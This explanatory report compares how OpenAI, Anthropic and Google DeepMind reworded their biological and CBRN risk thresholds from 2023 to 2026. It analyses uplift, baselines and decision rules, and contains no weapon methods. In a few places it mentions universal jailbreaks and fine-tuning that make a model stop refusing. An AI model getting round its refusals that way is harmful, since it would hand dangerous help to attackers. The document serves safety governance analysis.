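# How AI developers reworded their biological risk thresholds, 2023 to 2025, and what that did to their verdicts

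## What a biological risk threshold is and how to take one apart

A biological risk threshold is a written statement of how much help with biological weapons an AI model must be able to give before its developer must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, each set such thresholds in a published policy. These policies, commonly called frameworks, are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each also covers other dangers, such as cyberattacks, and each has at some point grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN.

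All three companies reworded their biological thresholds between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so again in 2026. Over the same years, their verdicts (published statements on whether a given model has reached a threshold) also began to change. When a new verdict follows soon after new wording, an outsider cannot immediately tell whether the model became more dangerous or the definition changed.

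### If a model can do X, safeguard Y comes first

The people who devised these policies wanted companies to commit in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea with the evaluation organization METR in 2023, describes the original formula. A company would declare that training a model with a certain level of capability is unsafe unless certain protections are in place. The author's first goal was to get developers to work urgently on those protections.

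Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI followed three months later. OpenAI has since explained that it wrote its framework well before its models came near the capabilities in question, as a guide for spotting progress and planning the response. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to produce policies of this kind. METR noted that three companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had detailed ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies.

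OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's second version, states the promise most plainly. A model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind calls a threshold a critical capability level, or CCL. The company traces the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the CCL as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to lead to that harm.

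Some safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help. Developers monitor accounts, filter the model's answers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who has the weights may be able to make the model stop refusing.

Developers assess their own models. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Outsiders learn the verdict mainly from the system card, a report on safety tests that the developer publishes with a new model (Google DeepMind calls it a model card). The card is not always published on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, which critics called a breach of the company's public commitments.

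### The versions

To understand a verdict, a reader needs the version of the framework that was in force when the developer reached it. Anthropic keeps a dated list of its versions, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes one too. OpenAI (2023) labeled its first version a beta.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (September 19) | 2.0 (October 15) | 2.1 (March 31), 2.2 (May 14) | 3.0 (February 24), 3.1 (April 2), 3.2 (April 29), 3.3 (May 26), 3.4 (July 8) |
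| OpenAI | Beta (December 18) | none | 2 (April 15) | none |
| Google DeepMind | none | 1.0 (May 17) | 2.0 (February 4), 3.0 (September 22) | 3.1 (April 17) |

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed for biology. Anthropic's version 2.1 added a new CBRN threshold, for help to state weapons programs, though the company described the version as a set of minor updates. Version 3.3, another point release, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 2.2 only amended a footnote about which insiders the company's security had to withstand.

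OpenAI found that an upcoming model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it would revise its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. OpenAI has not yet published a successor to the April 2025 text. A companion document that OpenAI (2026) issued in May, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps that text as the foundation.

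### Uplift and baseline

Most biological thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated set of other resources, called the baseline.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 people with only the internet to help them attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon, and 10 succeed. Another 100 people with the same training have both the internet and the model, and 25 succeed. The uplift is 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks template for developers, suggests this kind of test, in which technically trained non-experts perform safe stand-in tasks with and without the model.

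An uplift ratio should be reported with its baseline. If the model raises the success rate from 2 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the uplift is again 2.5, though only three more people per 1,000 have succeeded.

The choice of baseline can also change the uplift, even when the model stays the same. If the comparison group had last year's chatbots and 20 of its members then succeeded, the uplift would drop from 2.5 to 1.25. Developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic's 2025 versions use the online resources of 2023, Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Amazon's is publicly available research and tools.

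*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three developers belong, sets out the considerations for choosing between a fixed baseline and one that moves as tools improve. With a moving baseline, each new model may look like a small step while the total help available keeps growing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 people succeed with the original tools, and that each new model enables half again as many to succeed as the best tools before it, then becomes part of the baseline. Successes per 100 people rise from 10 to 15, then to about 23, then to about 34. Every model scores 1.5 against the moving baseline, but the third scores 3.4 against the original tools. If a developer set its threshold at an uplift of 2, the second model would cross it on a fixed baseline, but no model would ever cross it on a moving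 one.

A moving baseline does have an advantage, because once other companies' models offer the same help to anyone who asks, comparing a new model with the internet of several years ago no longer measures what its release would add. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run, but leaves the question open. For comparing verdicts from different years, though, a fixed baseline is much more useful because every model is compared with the same thing.

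### The six parts of a threshold

The following threshold is invented, and no developer uses it:

> We will apply stronger safeguards once our tests show that, out of every 100 people with basic training in biology, at least 20 more could produce a known biological agent with the model than with the internet of 2023.

A biological risk threshold has six parts: who gets the help, what they get help doing, which weapon is involved, how much help they get, what baseline it is compared with, and what decision rule applies. The decision rule specifies what the developer does with the evidence, including inconclusive evidence. In the table, one part changes at a time while the other five stay the same. "Easier" means a less capable model would reach the threshold, so the safeguards would be required sooner.

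| Part | Invented wording | Changed to | Threshold becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | people with basic training in biology | people with no scientific training | Harder to reach: the model must make up for missing laboratory skills |
| To do what | produce | produce and release | Harder: some people who manage production will fail at release |
| Which weapon | a known biological agent | a newly designed agent | Harder: the model must help with the design as well |
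| How much | at least 20 more | at least 5 more | Easier |
| Baseline | the internet of 2023 | any tool available today | Harder, as long as tools keep improving |
| Decision rule | once our tests show | unless our tests rule out | Easier: an unclear result now counts as reaching it |

Changing the first part has a less predictable effect than its row suggests. If the invented sentence were about people with doctorates in microbiology, the threshold could be easier to reach, because they need less help than beginners. But if 85 of every 100 could already produce the agent with the internet of 2023, no model could add 20 more. A threshold about experts makes more sense for a weapon they could not already make, and the expert thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members mostly concern novel or highly dangerous weapons.

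The second part can sharply reduce a result. If half of those who can produce the agent could also release it, with or without the model, then 20 extra producers become 10 extra attackers, and a model that reached the invented threshold now falls well short. Practical obstacles also reduce the result. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not be enough, because a person also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. Amazon and Meta accordingly include words such as "reliably" or "consistently" in their thresholds, so a single lucky success would not meet them.

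None of the real thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's collection has a number where the invented one has "at least 20 more". Developers instead write "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which, according to the brief, leaves the level of acceptable uplift to their judgment. Two companies could run the same study, get the same figures and disagree about whether the uplift was significant, without either breaking its own policy.

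The decision rule matters most when the evidence is weak. A small study might give a best estimate that the model enables 15 more people in every 100 to succeed, with a plausible range from 5 to 25. Under "once our tests show", the model is below the threshold, because the tests have not shown an increase of 20. Under "unless our tests rule out", the same model has reached it, because an increase of 20 is within the range. METR's template uses the stricter rule. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability must put the protections in place or halt until it can. A verdict that a model has reached a threshold because tests cannot rule it out is usually called precautionary. OpenAI gave one in August 2026, in cybersecurity rather than biology, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model.

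In practice, developers seldom change only one part of a threshold at a time. If a developer replaced "basic training" with "no scientific training" and also cut the 20 to 5, its threshold would become harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. The net effect would depend on how particular models performed with particular people, so nobody could determine it from the wording alone.

### Four reasons a verdict can change

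When a developer judges one model to be below its threshold and the next to have reached it, the cause may be a change in the threshold's wording, the decision rule, the test cut-offs or measured performance.

Here, "wording" means the first five parts of the threshold. The decision rule needs separate attention because a developer can change it without changing the rest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the biological thresholds in a table near the front and explains several pages later how the company decides whether a model has crossed one. That decision combines test results with "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A reader who compared only the tables of two versions would miss any change to the decision rule.

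Developers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, and choose in advance a cut-off score that signals possible danger. OpenAI calls these scores indicative thresholds. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which can draw on expert opinion as well as scores, and sets them a little below the CCL so that the warning comes early. Reaching either kind does not mean that a model has reached the threshold in the framework. Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that it judges the model to be still far from the CCL and the risk acceptable. This changes the test for the next model without changing the wording of the CCL.

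In its template, METR asks developers to publish two easily confused kinds of score. One is low enough that a model scoring below it almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. The other is the developer's best guess at what a model with the capability would score. If a model scores between the two, the tests don't show whether it has the capability, and the verdict depends on the decision rule.

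Measured performance is the model's score, which may understate what it can do. Testers who give a model more attempts, better instructions or extra software tools often get higher scores. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought they were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world. A rise in scores from one system card to the next can therefore come from more thorough testing as well as from a more capable model.

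One way to tell whether the new rules or the new model changed the verdict is to apply the old rules to the new model and the new rules to the old model. "Rules" here means the wording, the decision rule and the cut-offs together. If the old model would have reached the threshold under the new rules, and the new model would have stayed below it under the old rules, the revision explains the changed verdict. If both results are reversed, the new model explains it. In other cases, both changes were needed, or either would have been enough alone. This method requires comparable test results for both models.

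### Comparing labels instead of definitions

The most common mistake in reading frameworks is to compare thresholds by their labels. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a threshold named High, and the Frontier Model Forum prints the two side by side. Both cover help with a known weapon for a person with some technical education, but Microsoft's High also includes a model that gives an expert meaningful help with a novel weapon. OpenAI places a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat under Critical, where it has promised to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The label "Medium" is also unreliable. Microsoft uses it for a model that gives an expert some assistance with a known threat, while OpenAI dropped it in April 2025, explaining that its two lower levels had played no operational part in its work.

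The numbers in these labels mislead in the same way. Anthropic's CBRN-3 is the lower of the two CBRN thresholds in the 2025 versions of its policy, and Google DeepMind's only critical level for these weapons is "CBRN uplift level 1". ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is the set of deployment and security safeguards that Anthropic ties to CBRN-3, not a capability level. Comparing one company's "ASL-3 model" with another's "High model" therefore compares a set of protections with a level of danger. A label's meaning can also change within one company. OpenAI kept the word "High" when it revised its framework in April 2025 but rewrote the definition.

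## Comparing versions: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 to April 2025

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels for CBRN threats: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The second version, of April 2025, has only High and Critical. It applies them to biological and chemical threats, because OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research.

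The following table shortens both texts but keeps OpenAI's key phrases in quotation marks.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model's information is about as useful as existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | "Meaningfully improved assistance" makes existing experts better able to create a known threat | No such level |
| High | An expert can develop a novel threat with the model, OR "meaningfully improved assistance" lets anyone with basic training in a relevant field (for example, an introductory undergraduate biology course) create a threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, lets a novice create a known threat. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
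| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat with the model, OR "meaningfully improved assistance" lets anyone create a known threat, OR the model, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat with the model, OR the model, once connected to equipment, completes the whole cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |

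An "OR" means a model reaches the level by meeting any one of the alternatives. Deleting an alternative can therefore make a level harder to reach but never easier. OpenAI uses "highly dangerous" to mean comparable to a new Class A agent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reserve that class for agents that spread easily and have high death rates.

In the beta, OpenAI put helping experts with known threats at Medium because experts already have the skills, and a professional reputation, which limits the added risk. It put novel threats at High, even weak ones, as a "leading indicator" of catastrophic new threats for which vaccines and other defenses might not exist. Helping people with basic training was also High, because it would greatly widen access to weapons, and biological and chemical weapons are less demanding in materials than the other weapons it covered. OpenAI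 called all the levels above Low "speculative" and expected research to refine them.

The two versions also apply the levels to different things. Under the beta, OpenAI scored a model once before safeguards and once after them, and could release it if the score after safeguards was Medium or lower. In the April 2025 version, High describes what the model can do, and safeguards do not lower it. A model that scored High before safeguards and Medium after them under the beta would now be a High model with safeguards. In older documents, "Medium" may refer to either score.

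### What each change did

The next table sorts the same wording by what a model can do.

| What the model can do | Level in 2023 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert create a known threat | Medium | None |
| Help an expert develop a novel threat that is not highly dangerous | High | None |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
| Help a person with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
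| Help a person with no training create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Complete the whole cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Critical | Critical |

The fifth row lists High under 2025 because a model that can guide a complete beginner through the work could almost certainly guide someone with basic training too.

Dropping Low and Medium did not make either of the remaining levels easier or harder to reach. OpenAI explained in the second version's change log that it dropped them because they played no operational part, which is nearly right. OpenAI did not have to add safeguards when a model reached Medium, but it did have to bring a High model's score down to Medium with safeguards before releasing it.

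The move from four levels to two also left outsiders with less information about each model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regrets the change in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He concedes that the lower levels may have had no function, since every decent model would by then be at least Medium and nobody objected to releasing one. But the four levels gave him a scale on which to place a model. He had tentatively put GPT-4 Turbo at 1.7 for CBRN on the beta's scale, where 1 is Low and 4 is Critical. With two levels, OpenAI gives the same verdict on a model well short of High as on one just below it. OpenAI still promises to publish its capability evaluations for each category with major releases, so readers can recover some of the missing scale from the scores.

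Removing the expert criterion from High made that level harder to reach. Suppose a model helps a virologist develop a new but weak agent and gives undergraduates hardly any help. The beta would have rated that model High. Under the second version, it reaches no threshold, so the framework requires no additional safeguards for biology.

The number of models that fall into that gap is uncertain. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, his commentary on the first version, Mowshowitz had called the beta's CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess". He doubted that a novel threat and a highly dangerous novel threat were far apart, and guessed that a model capable of the first in testing could be capable of the second when used by a dedicated expert. If he is right, few models will fall between the two, but a model could go from no level to Critical with little notice. The beta's weaker test was meant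 to provide an early warning. In the second version, that warning depends on the Safety Advisory Group, which may order deeper testing of a model if automated results suggest that it is approaching Critical.

Deleting "anyone" made Critical harder to reach, but it had less effect on which models the framework covers, because a model that lets untrained people make a known threat still counts as High. Mowshowitz thought this pair of tests was nearly identical too. He argued that with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory course in six months. His argument may understate the difference, since making a weapon also takes laboratory practice, but an introductory course does not provide much of that either.

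In 2023 he proposed putting both tests in each pair at the same level, either High or Critical. OpenAI's revision did reduce each pair to one test. For known threats it kept the test that a less capable model can meet (help to people with basic training), so the framework still covered all the known threats it had covered before. It kept the more demanding test for novel threats and therefore no longer covered the weaker ones.

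The remaining edits are smaller:

- **"Known".** The beta's High covered any CBRN threat that a person with basic training could create, while the second version's covers known ones. This is harder to reach on paper. In practice a model that could take a novice all the way to a novel agent would very probably manage an existing one.
- **"Novice".** OpenAI replaced "basic training in a relevant field" with "a basic relevant technical background" and dropped the example of a biology course. The two phrases describe much the same people. Without the example, though, OpenAI has more room to decide who counts, which could make the level either easier or harder to reach.
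- **Automation.** The last alternative under Critical now covers biological threats only. A model that made a regulated chemical weapon without human help would have been Critical in 2023, and this alternative no longer catches it.

### The 2021 baseline

Only the change from "meaningfully improved" to "meaningful counterfactual" assistance could make the High threshold much easier to reach. Counterfactual assistance is another name for uplift, and the second version defines the baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

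The beta had no explicit baseline at High. Its Low level compared the model with "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines. A mock scorecard in the same document, with letters in place of results, sketched a possible test. One group would use a search engine and GPT to write instructions for developing a biological agent, and another would use only a search engine.

Whether the 2021 baseline makes High easier to reach depends on what "existing" meant in the beta. If it meant textbooks and search engines, very little changed, because search engines were not much better guides to biology in 2023 than in 2021. If it meant everything available on the day of the test, including earlier chatbots, the beta's baseline moved over time. The beta's text allows both readings, and OpenAI ruled out the second when it chose a fixed year.

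A model released in 2025 might help an undergraduate far more than the tools of 2021 did, but barely more than rival chatbots already on the market. It would be High under the second version, but under the beta OpenAI could have argued that it offered no meaningful improvement on existing resources. Conversely, a model that helps experts with weak novel threats can meet the beta's threshold but not the second version's.

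The words "unlimited access", however, make High slightly harder to reach. They give the comparison group every tool available in 2021, including some that a real novice might have been unable to get or afford, which raises the baseline a little.

OpenAI chose 2021 as its baseline for biology, but in the same table it measures a model's contribution to AI research against its own researchers' position in 2024. Mowshowitz asks why that baseline is so late, since models in April 2025 would already have been very close to the AI research threshold if OpenAI had measured from 2021. The earlier baseline in biology credits the model with more of the help that people now receive from AI.

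The revised framework is as vague as the original about how much the model must help. OpenAI does not specify how many novices the model must enable at High, so the wording fits a model that helps one in a thousand succeed as well as one that helps most of them. The second version also states no baseline at Critical, which requires only that the model "can enable" an expert.

Mowshowitz's overall judgment was that OpenAI had "strengthened" the biological and chemical thresholds and that they now made more sense. It is easy to agree that they make more sense, because the overlapping pairs are gone. "Strengthened" fits the change to the baseline, but not the removal of the half of the High threshold that covered experts, which he does not discuss in his summary of the new thresholds.

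### What OpenAI explained

OpenAI gave four general reasons for the revision, which had little to do with biology. It expected that models would soon need real safeguards, and it wanted faster tests because it was releasing models more often. It also wanted to share its latest thinking with a growing number of rival developers, and it had learned from a year of using such frameworks. When it announced the new version, OpenAI added that the two remaining levels "map to specific operational commitments".

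One principle in the change log helps explain the biological wording. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new route "with no ready precedent". In biology, this puts known threats under High and novel threats under Critical. Both deletions follow from this principle, since one removed experts developing novel threats from High and the other removed untrained people making known threats from Critical. The second version accordingly describes the harm behind High as more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known biological or chemical agents.

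OpenAI also introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

1. It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. It is measurable with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. It could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it, such as thousands of deaths.
4. It is "net new", meaning that the people in question could not already do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with tools such as those of 2021 and no frontier AI.
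5. It is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the harm comes at once or nobody can feasibly prevent it once the process has started.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for this list. OpenAI applies the criteria to whole categories of risk, such as biology and chemistry together, and does not connect them to particular deletions, but they suggest why it could remove two of the expert tests. Many experts could already make known agents in 2021, so help of the kind described under Medium would often not be net new. A weak novel agent might not kill enough people to count as severe. This second argument does not address the concern in the beta that weak agents were a sign of worse ones to come.

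Mowshowitz objects to the criteria themselves because they limit the framework to dangers that someone has already named and can measure. His objection is stronger for risks such as persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework, than for biological weapons, which OpenAI has tracked from the start and whose harm it has described in detail.

He also warns against relying on the change log because it is incomplete, and comparing the two texts confirms this for biology. The log has twelve entries, which OpenAI presents as the key changes. They cover the loss of Low and Medium and the move of nuclear and radiological risks. None covers the expert half of High, the deletion of "anyone" from Critical, the 2021 baseline or the definition of a novice. The beta required any proposal to change the framework to come with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The log includes no such evidence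 on the biological wording.

One entry describes a change in testing as "more detail". In the beta, OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned, or trained further, for the particular misuse, to see how dangerous they could become. The second version calls for testing a model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI intends to release the weights. A model may score lower without fine-tuning, which would make any threshold harder to reach in practice, however it is worded.

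OpenAI did not state in the beta what it would do if tests could neither show nor rule out a High capability. The "holistic judgment" in the second version leaves the same question open.

### From experts to novices?

Both versions of the framework count help to novices and help to experts, so the wording gives little support to describing the revision as a move from measuring one to measuring the other. In 2023, OpenAI's High threshold already included people with one introductory biology course, and the mock scorecard had separate tests for undergraduates with some biology coursework and for professionals with doctorates. The 2025 version still counts help to experts, under Critical.

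The account does not match the tests in the two versions. The beta had three tests about experts, one each at Medium, High and Critical, and two about people with little or no training, at High and Critical. The second version has one test for each group. OpenAI therefore removed two tests about experts and one about people with little or no training, and the difference arose because the beta had more tests about experts.

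The account is accurate only for High. A model could once reach that level by helping either experts or novices, and now can reach it only by helping novices. But the test for experts making known threats, which seems to be what most people would picture as the old "expert" standard, was at Medium. It never required stronger safeguards there, so removing it cannot have changed which models need them. Attributing a later verdict to a new focus on novices would require showing why the same model would not have reached High under the beta's novice test.

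Press coverage has also been unclear about who counts as a novice. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI's next models might enable people "with no scientific background" to create dangerous agents, and that some were likely to reach the company's "highest risk tier". High is the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, and it concerns people with a basic technical background. Fortune's description is closer to "anyone", the word OpenAI had deleted from its Critical threshold two months earlier. The error makes High sound harder to reach than it is, because a model has to give much more help to someone who has never studied science.

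### The wording since April 2025

OpenAI has not revised the biological thresholds since April 2025. In that version, it committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and said it expected to update the text again before any model reached Critical. Astra, the first model to reach Critical, did so before any such update. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the April 2025 definition of Critical to Astra's cyberattack skills. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra meets that definition and linked to the April 2025 framework as the one in force.

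OpenAI's promised rewrite of the framework may not change anything about biology. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and the security of OpenAI's research systems, but did not mention biological weapons. Axios observed that most of the framework dates from 2023. For biology, this is truer of the Critical threshold, whose two surviving alternatives OpenAI has barely altered, than of the High threshold, where the baseline and the restriction to known threats date from 2025.

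OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document written for Californian and European law, is the best guide to how OpenAI now interprets its own wording. It has three tiers for CBRN risks. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical definitions of April 2025 almost word for word, including the 2021 baseline. Tier 1 restores much of the dropped Low and Medium levels as a single tier, covering models that offer minimal advantage over public information or give experts "minor uplift".

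OpenAI's examples for each tier set the High threshold higher than its wording might suggest. A model can still be in Tier 1 if it gives step-by-step instructions with specific parameters and fixes common failures without being asked. It reaches Tier 2 when its help resembles a conversation with a specialist and makes troubleshooting succeed. The Tier 2 example also describes information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, but OpenAI gives no year for that comparison.

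## Comparing versions: Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds, September 2023 to July 2026

OpenAI revised its biological thresholds once, while Anthropic has revised its own more often. Anthropic's lower threshold, CBRN-3, which covers help to people with basic technical training, has kept nearly the same main wording since October 2024. Its higher threshold, CBRN-4, which covers help to expert teams, has had three definitions since it was introduced in March 2025.

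The labels also changed. The lower threshold began in 2023 as part of the definition of an "ASL-3 model", became CBRN-3 in March 2025 and appears in the 2026 system cards as CB-1. The higher one was CBRN-4 in the 2025 versions and is CB-2 in the 2026 cards.

### Version 1.0: a rise in risk

Under Anthropic's September 2023 policy, a model belonged to ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". The policy did not specify whom the model had to help. Anthropic measured the increase against "today's baseline level of risk" from sources such as search engines and textbooks. Catastrophic harm meant thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without the model.

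This definition covered any misuse on that scale, including cyberattacks, by any attacker short of a state. Anthropic expected the risk to rise first from non-state attackers such as terrorist groups. It deferred threats from states, and from about ten groups with state-level resources or backing, to higher safety levels it had not yet defined.

A footnote excluded other advanced AI systems from the baseline, which made it stricter than the main sentence suggests. A model could drop back from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological attack improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because a competitor's chatbot had begun to offer the same help. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company uses the others' models to excuse its own.

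This wording is weak because risk depends on things that no test of a model can measure, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. Anthropic recognized the problem and planned to identify the most worrying kinds of attack, decide which capabilities would raise the risk of each too far, and then design tests for those capabilities. It wrote that the second step would require defining both the baseline and what counted as a significant increase. The next version of its policy defined the baseline but not the increase.

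### Version 2.0: a person with a basic technical background

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was the first to specify whom a model would have to help to reach the threshold. The threshold became the ability to "significantly help" people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

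In an appendix, Anthropic bases the threshold on a comparison of what potential attackers could achieve with "full model access versus 2023-level online resources". It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. The 2023 baseline first appeared in October 2024, and the 2025 versions, 2.1 and 2.2, repeat the passage word for word.

| Part | 1.0 (2023) | 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 and 2025) | 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
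|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone short of a state or a state-backed group | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | Unchanged |
| To do what | Cause catastrophic harm | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Unchanged |
| Which weapon | Any, including cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | Chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| How much | Risk rises "substantially" | "Significantly help" | Unchanged |
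| Baseline | Existing sources such as search engines and textbooks, excluding other advanced AI | Online resources of 2023 | None stated |

The 2024 wording made the threshold harder to reach in one respect. A model that helped trained virologists invent a new method of attack, but was of little use to anyone else, would have been an ASL-3 model under version 1.0 if it raised the risk substantially. Under version 2.0 it would have reached no threshold, because virologists have far more than a basic background. Six months later OpenAI similarly removed experts from its High threshold, but it kept a threshold for the most dangerous expert uses. Anthropic had no such threshold until March 2025. The gap may have mattered little in practice, since a model that capable would very probably also help a science graduate with a known agent.

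The threshold became easier to reach in another respect, because version 1.0 counted only catastrophic harm, while version 2.0 set no minimum scale of harm. A model that helped graduates make a crude chemical weapon able to kill a dozen people could have met the 2024 wording but not the 2023 wording.

The assumptions about money and time also make the threshold easier to reach, because a model's help shows only when people have the means to use it. In an invented example, 100 science graduates with no budget and one weekend to attempt a stand-in task might all fail with or without the model, so no uplift would appear. If they had a laboratory and a year, perhaps 2 would succeed with the internet of 2023 and 8 with the same model.

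Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison "is hard to make in practice". A volunteer who joins a study in 2026, for instance, may have learned a lot from chatbots since 2023. The company said it used a fixed year to see how much risk the current generations of models create.

Anthropic did not define "significantly". In another footnote in the same appendix, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, the company kept a private list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections, and planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders therefore know whom a model must help to reach the threshold and what Anthropic compares the model with, but not how much the model must help. The 2026 versions do not mention the list.

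Anthropic said it chose this threshold because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and because the company saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. The change log to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) adds that the company was concerned about large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. The most likely cause is a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals. "Significantly help" thus mainly reflects a concern about how many people could attack, so a model that helped one exceptional graduate would matter less than one that gave moderate help to thousands.

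The change log to version 2.0 covers testing schedules, security and new internal reports. It mentions new capability thresholds in general terms, but not that they specified who was being helped or fixed the baseline at 2023. A reader could find those changes only by comparing the two texts, including the appendix. Anthropic's page of past versions now offers marked-up comparisons (redlines) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which are three of the four versions that changed the biological thresholds.

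The decision rule changed at the same time. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would pause to investigate if a model set off tests chosen in advance. From version 2.0, the company had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had reached the threshold. This change made the threshold easier to reach, whatever its wording.

### Whether the baseline includes AI

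The phrase "2023-level online resources" is ambiguous about whether it includes AI systems. ChatGPT and Claude 2 were both online in 2023, so a literal reading includes them, but version 1.0 excluded other advanced AI systems, and the phrase may be meant to continue that exclusion.

By Anthropic's own estimate, the difference was small. In version 1.0, Anthropic judged that Claude 2 and similar models gave information related to catastrophic misuse but did not raise the risk much above that from search engines. The models sometimes offered information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be of much use. A comparison group with Claude 2 should therefore do only slightly better than one with a search engine, which would make the threshold only slightly harder to reach.

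Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the appendix of detailed thresholds, along with the 2023 baseline and the assumptions about funding, time and expertise. The wording of the lower threshold no longer prevents Anthropic from comparing a new model with chatbots already on the market, though the company does not appear to have done so. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still measured uplift against what a team could achieve without newer models, and gave the best models of 2023 as its point of comparison. But it could now change this practice without revising the policy.

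Version 3.3 restored a baseline to the policy, but only for the higher threshold. A footnote refers to a world with no access to AI models better than those of 2023. The baseline therefore includes that year's chatbots, a point the earlier wording had left unclear.

### Version 2.1: a threshold for state programs

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) labelled the existing threshold CBRN-3 without changing its wording, and added CBRN-4 above it. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic listed three ways a model might do this: designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers.

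The appendix has a more definite test. To meet it, a model must enable a team with skills "equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

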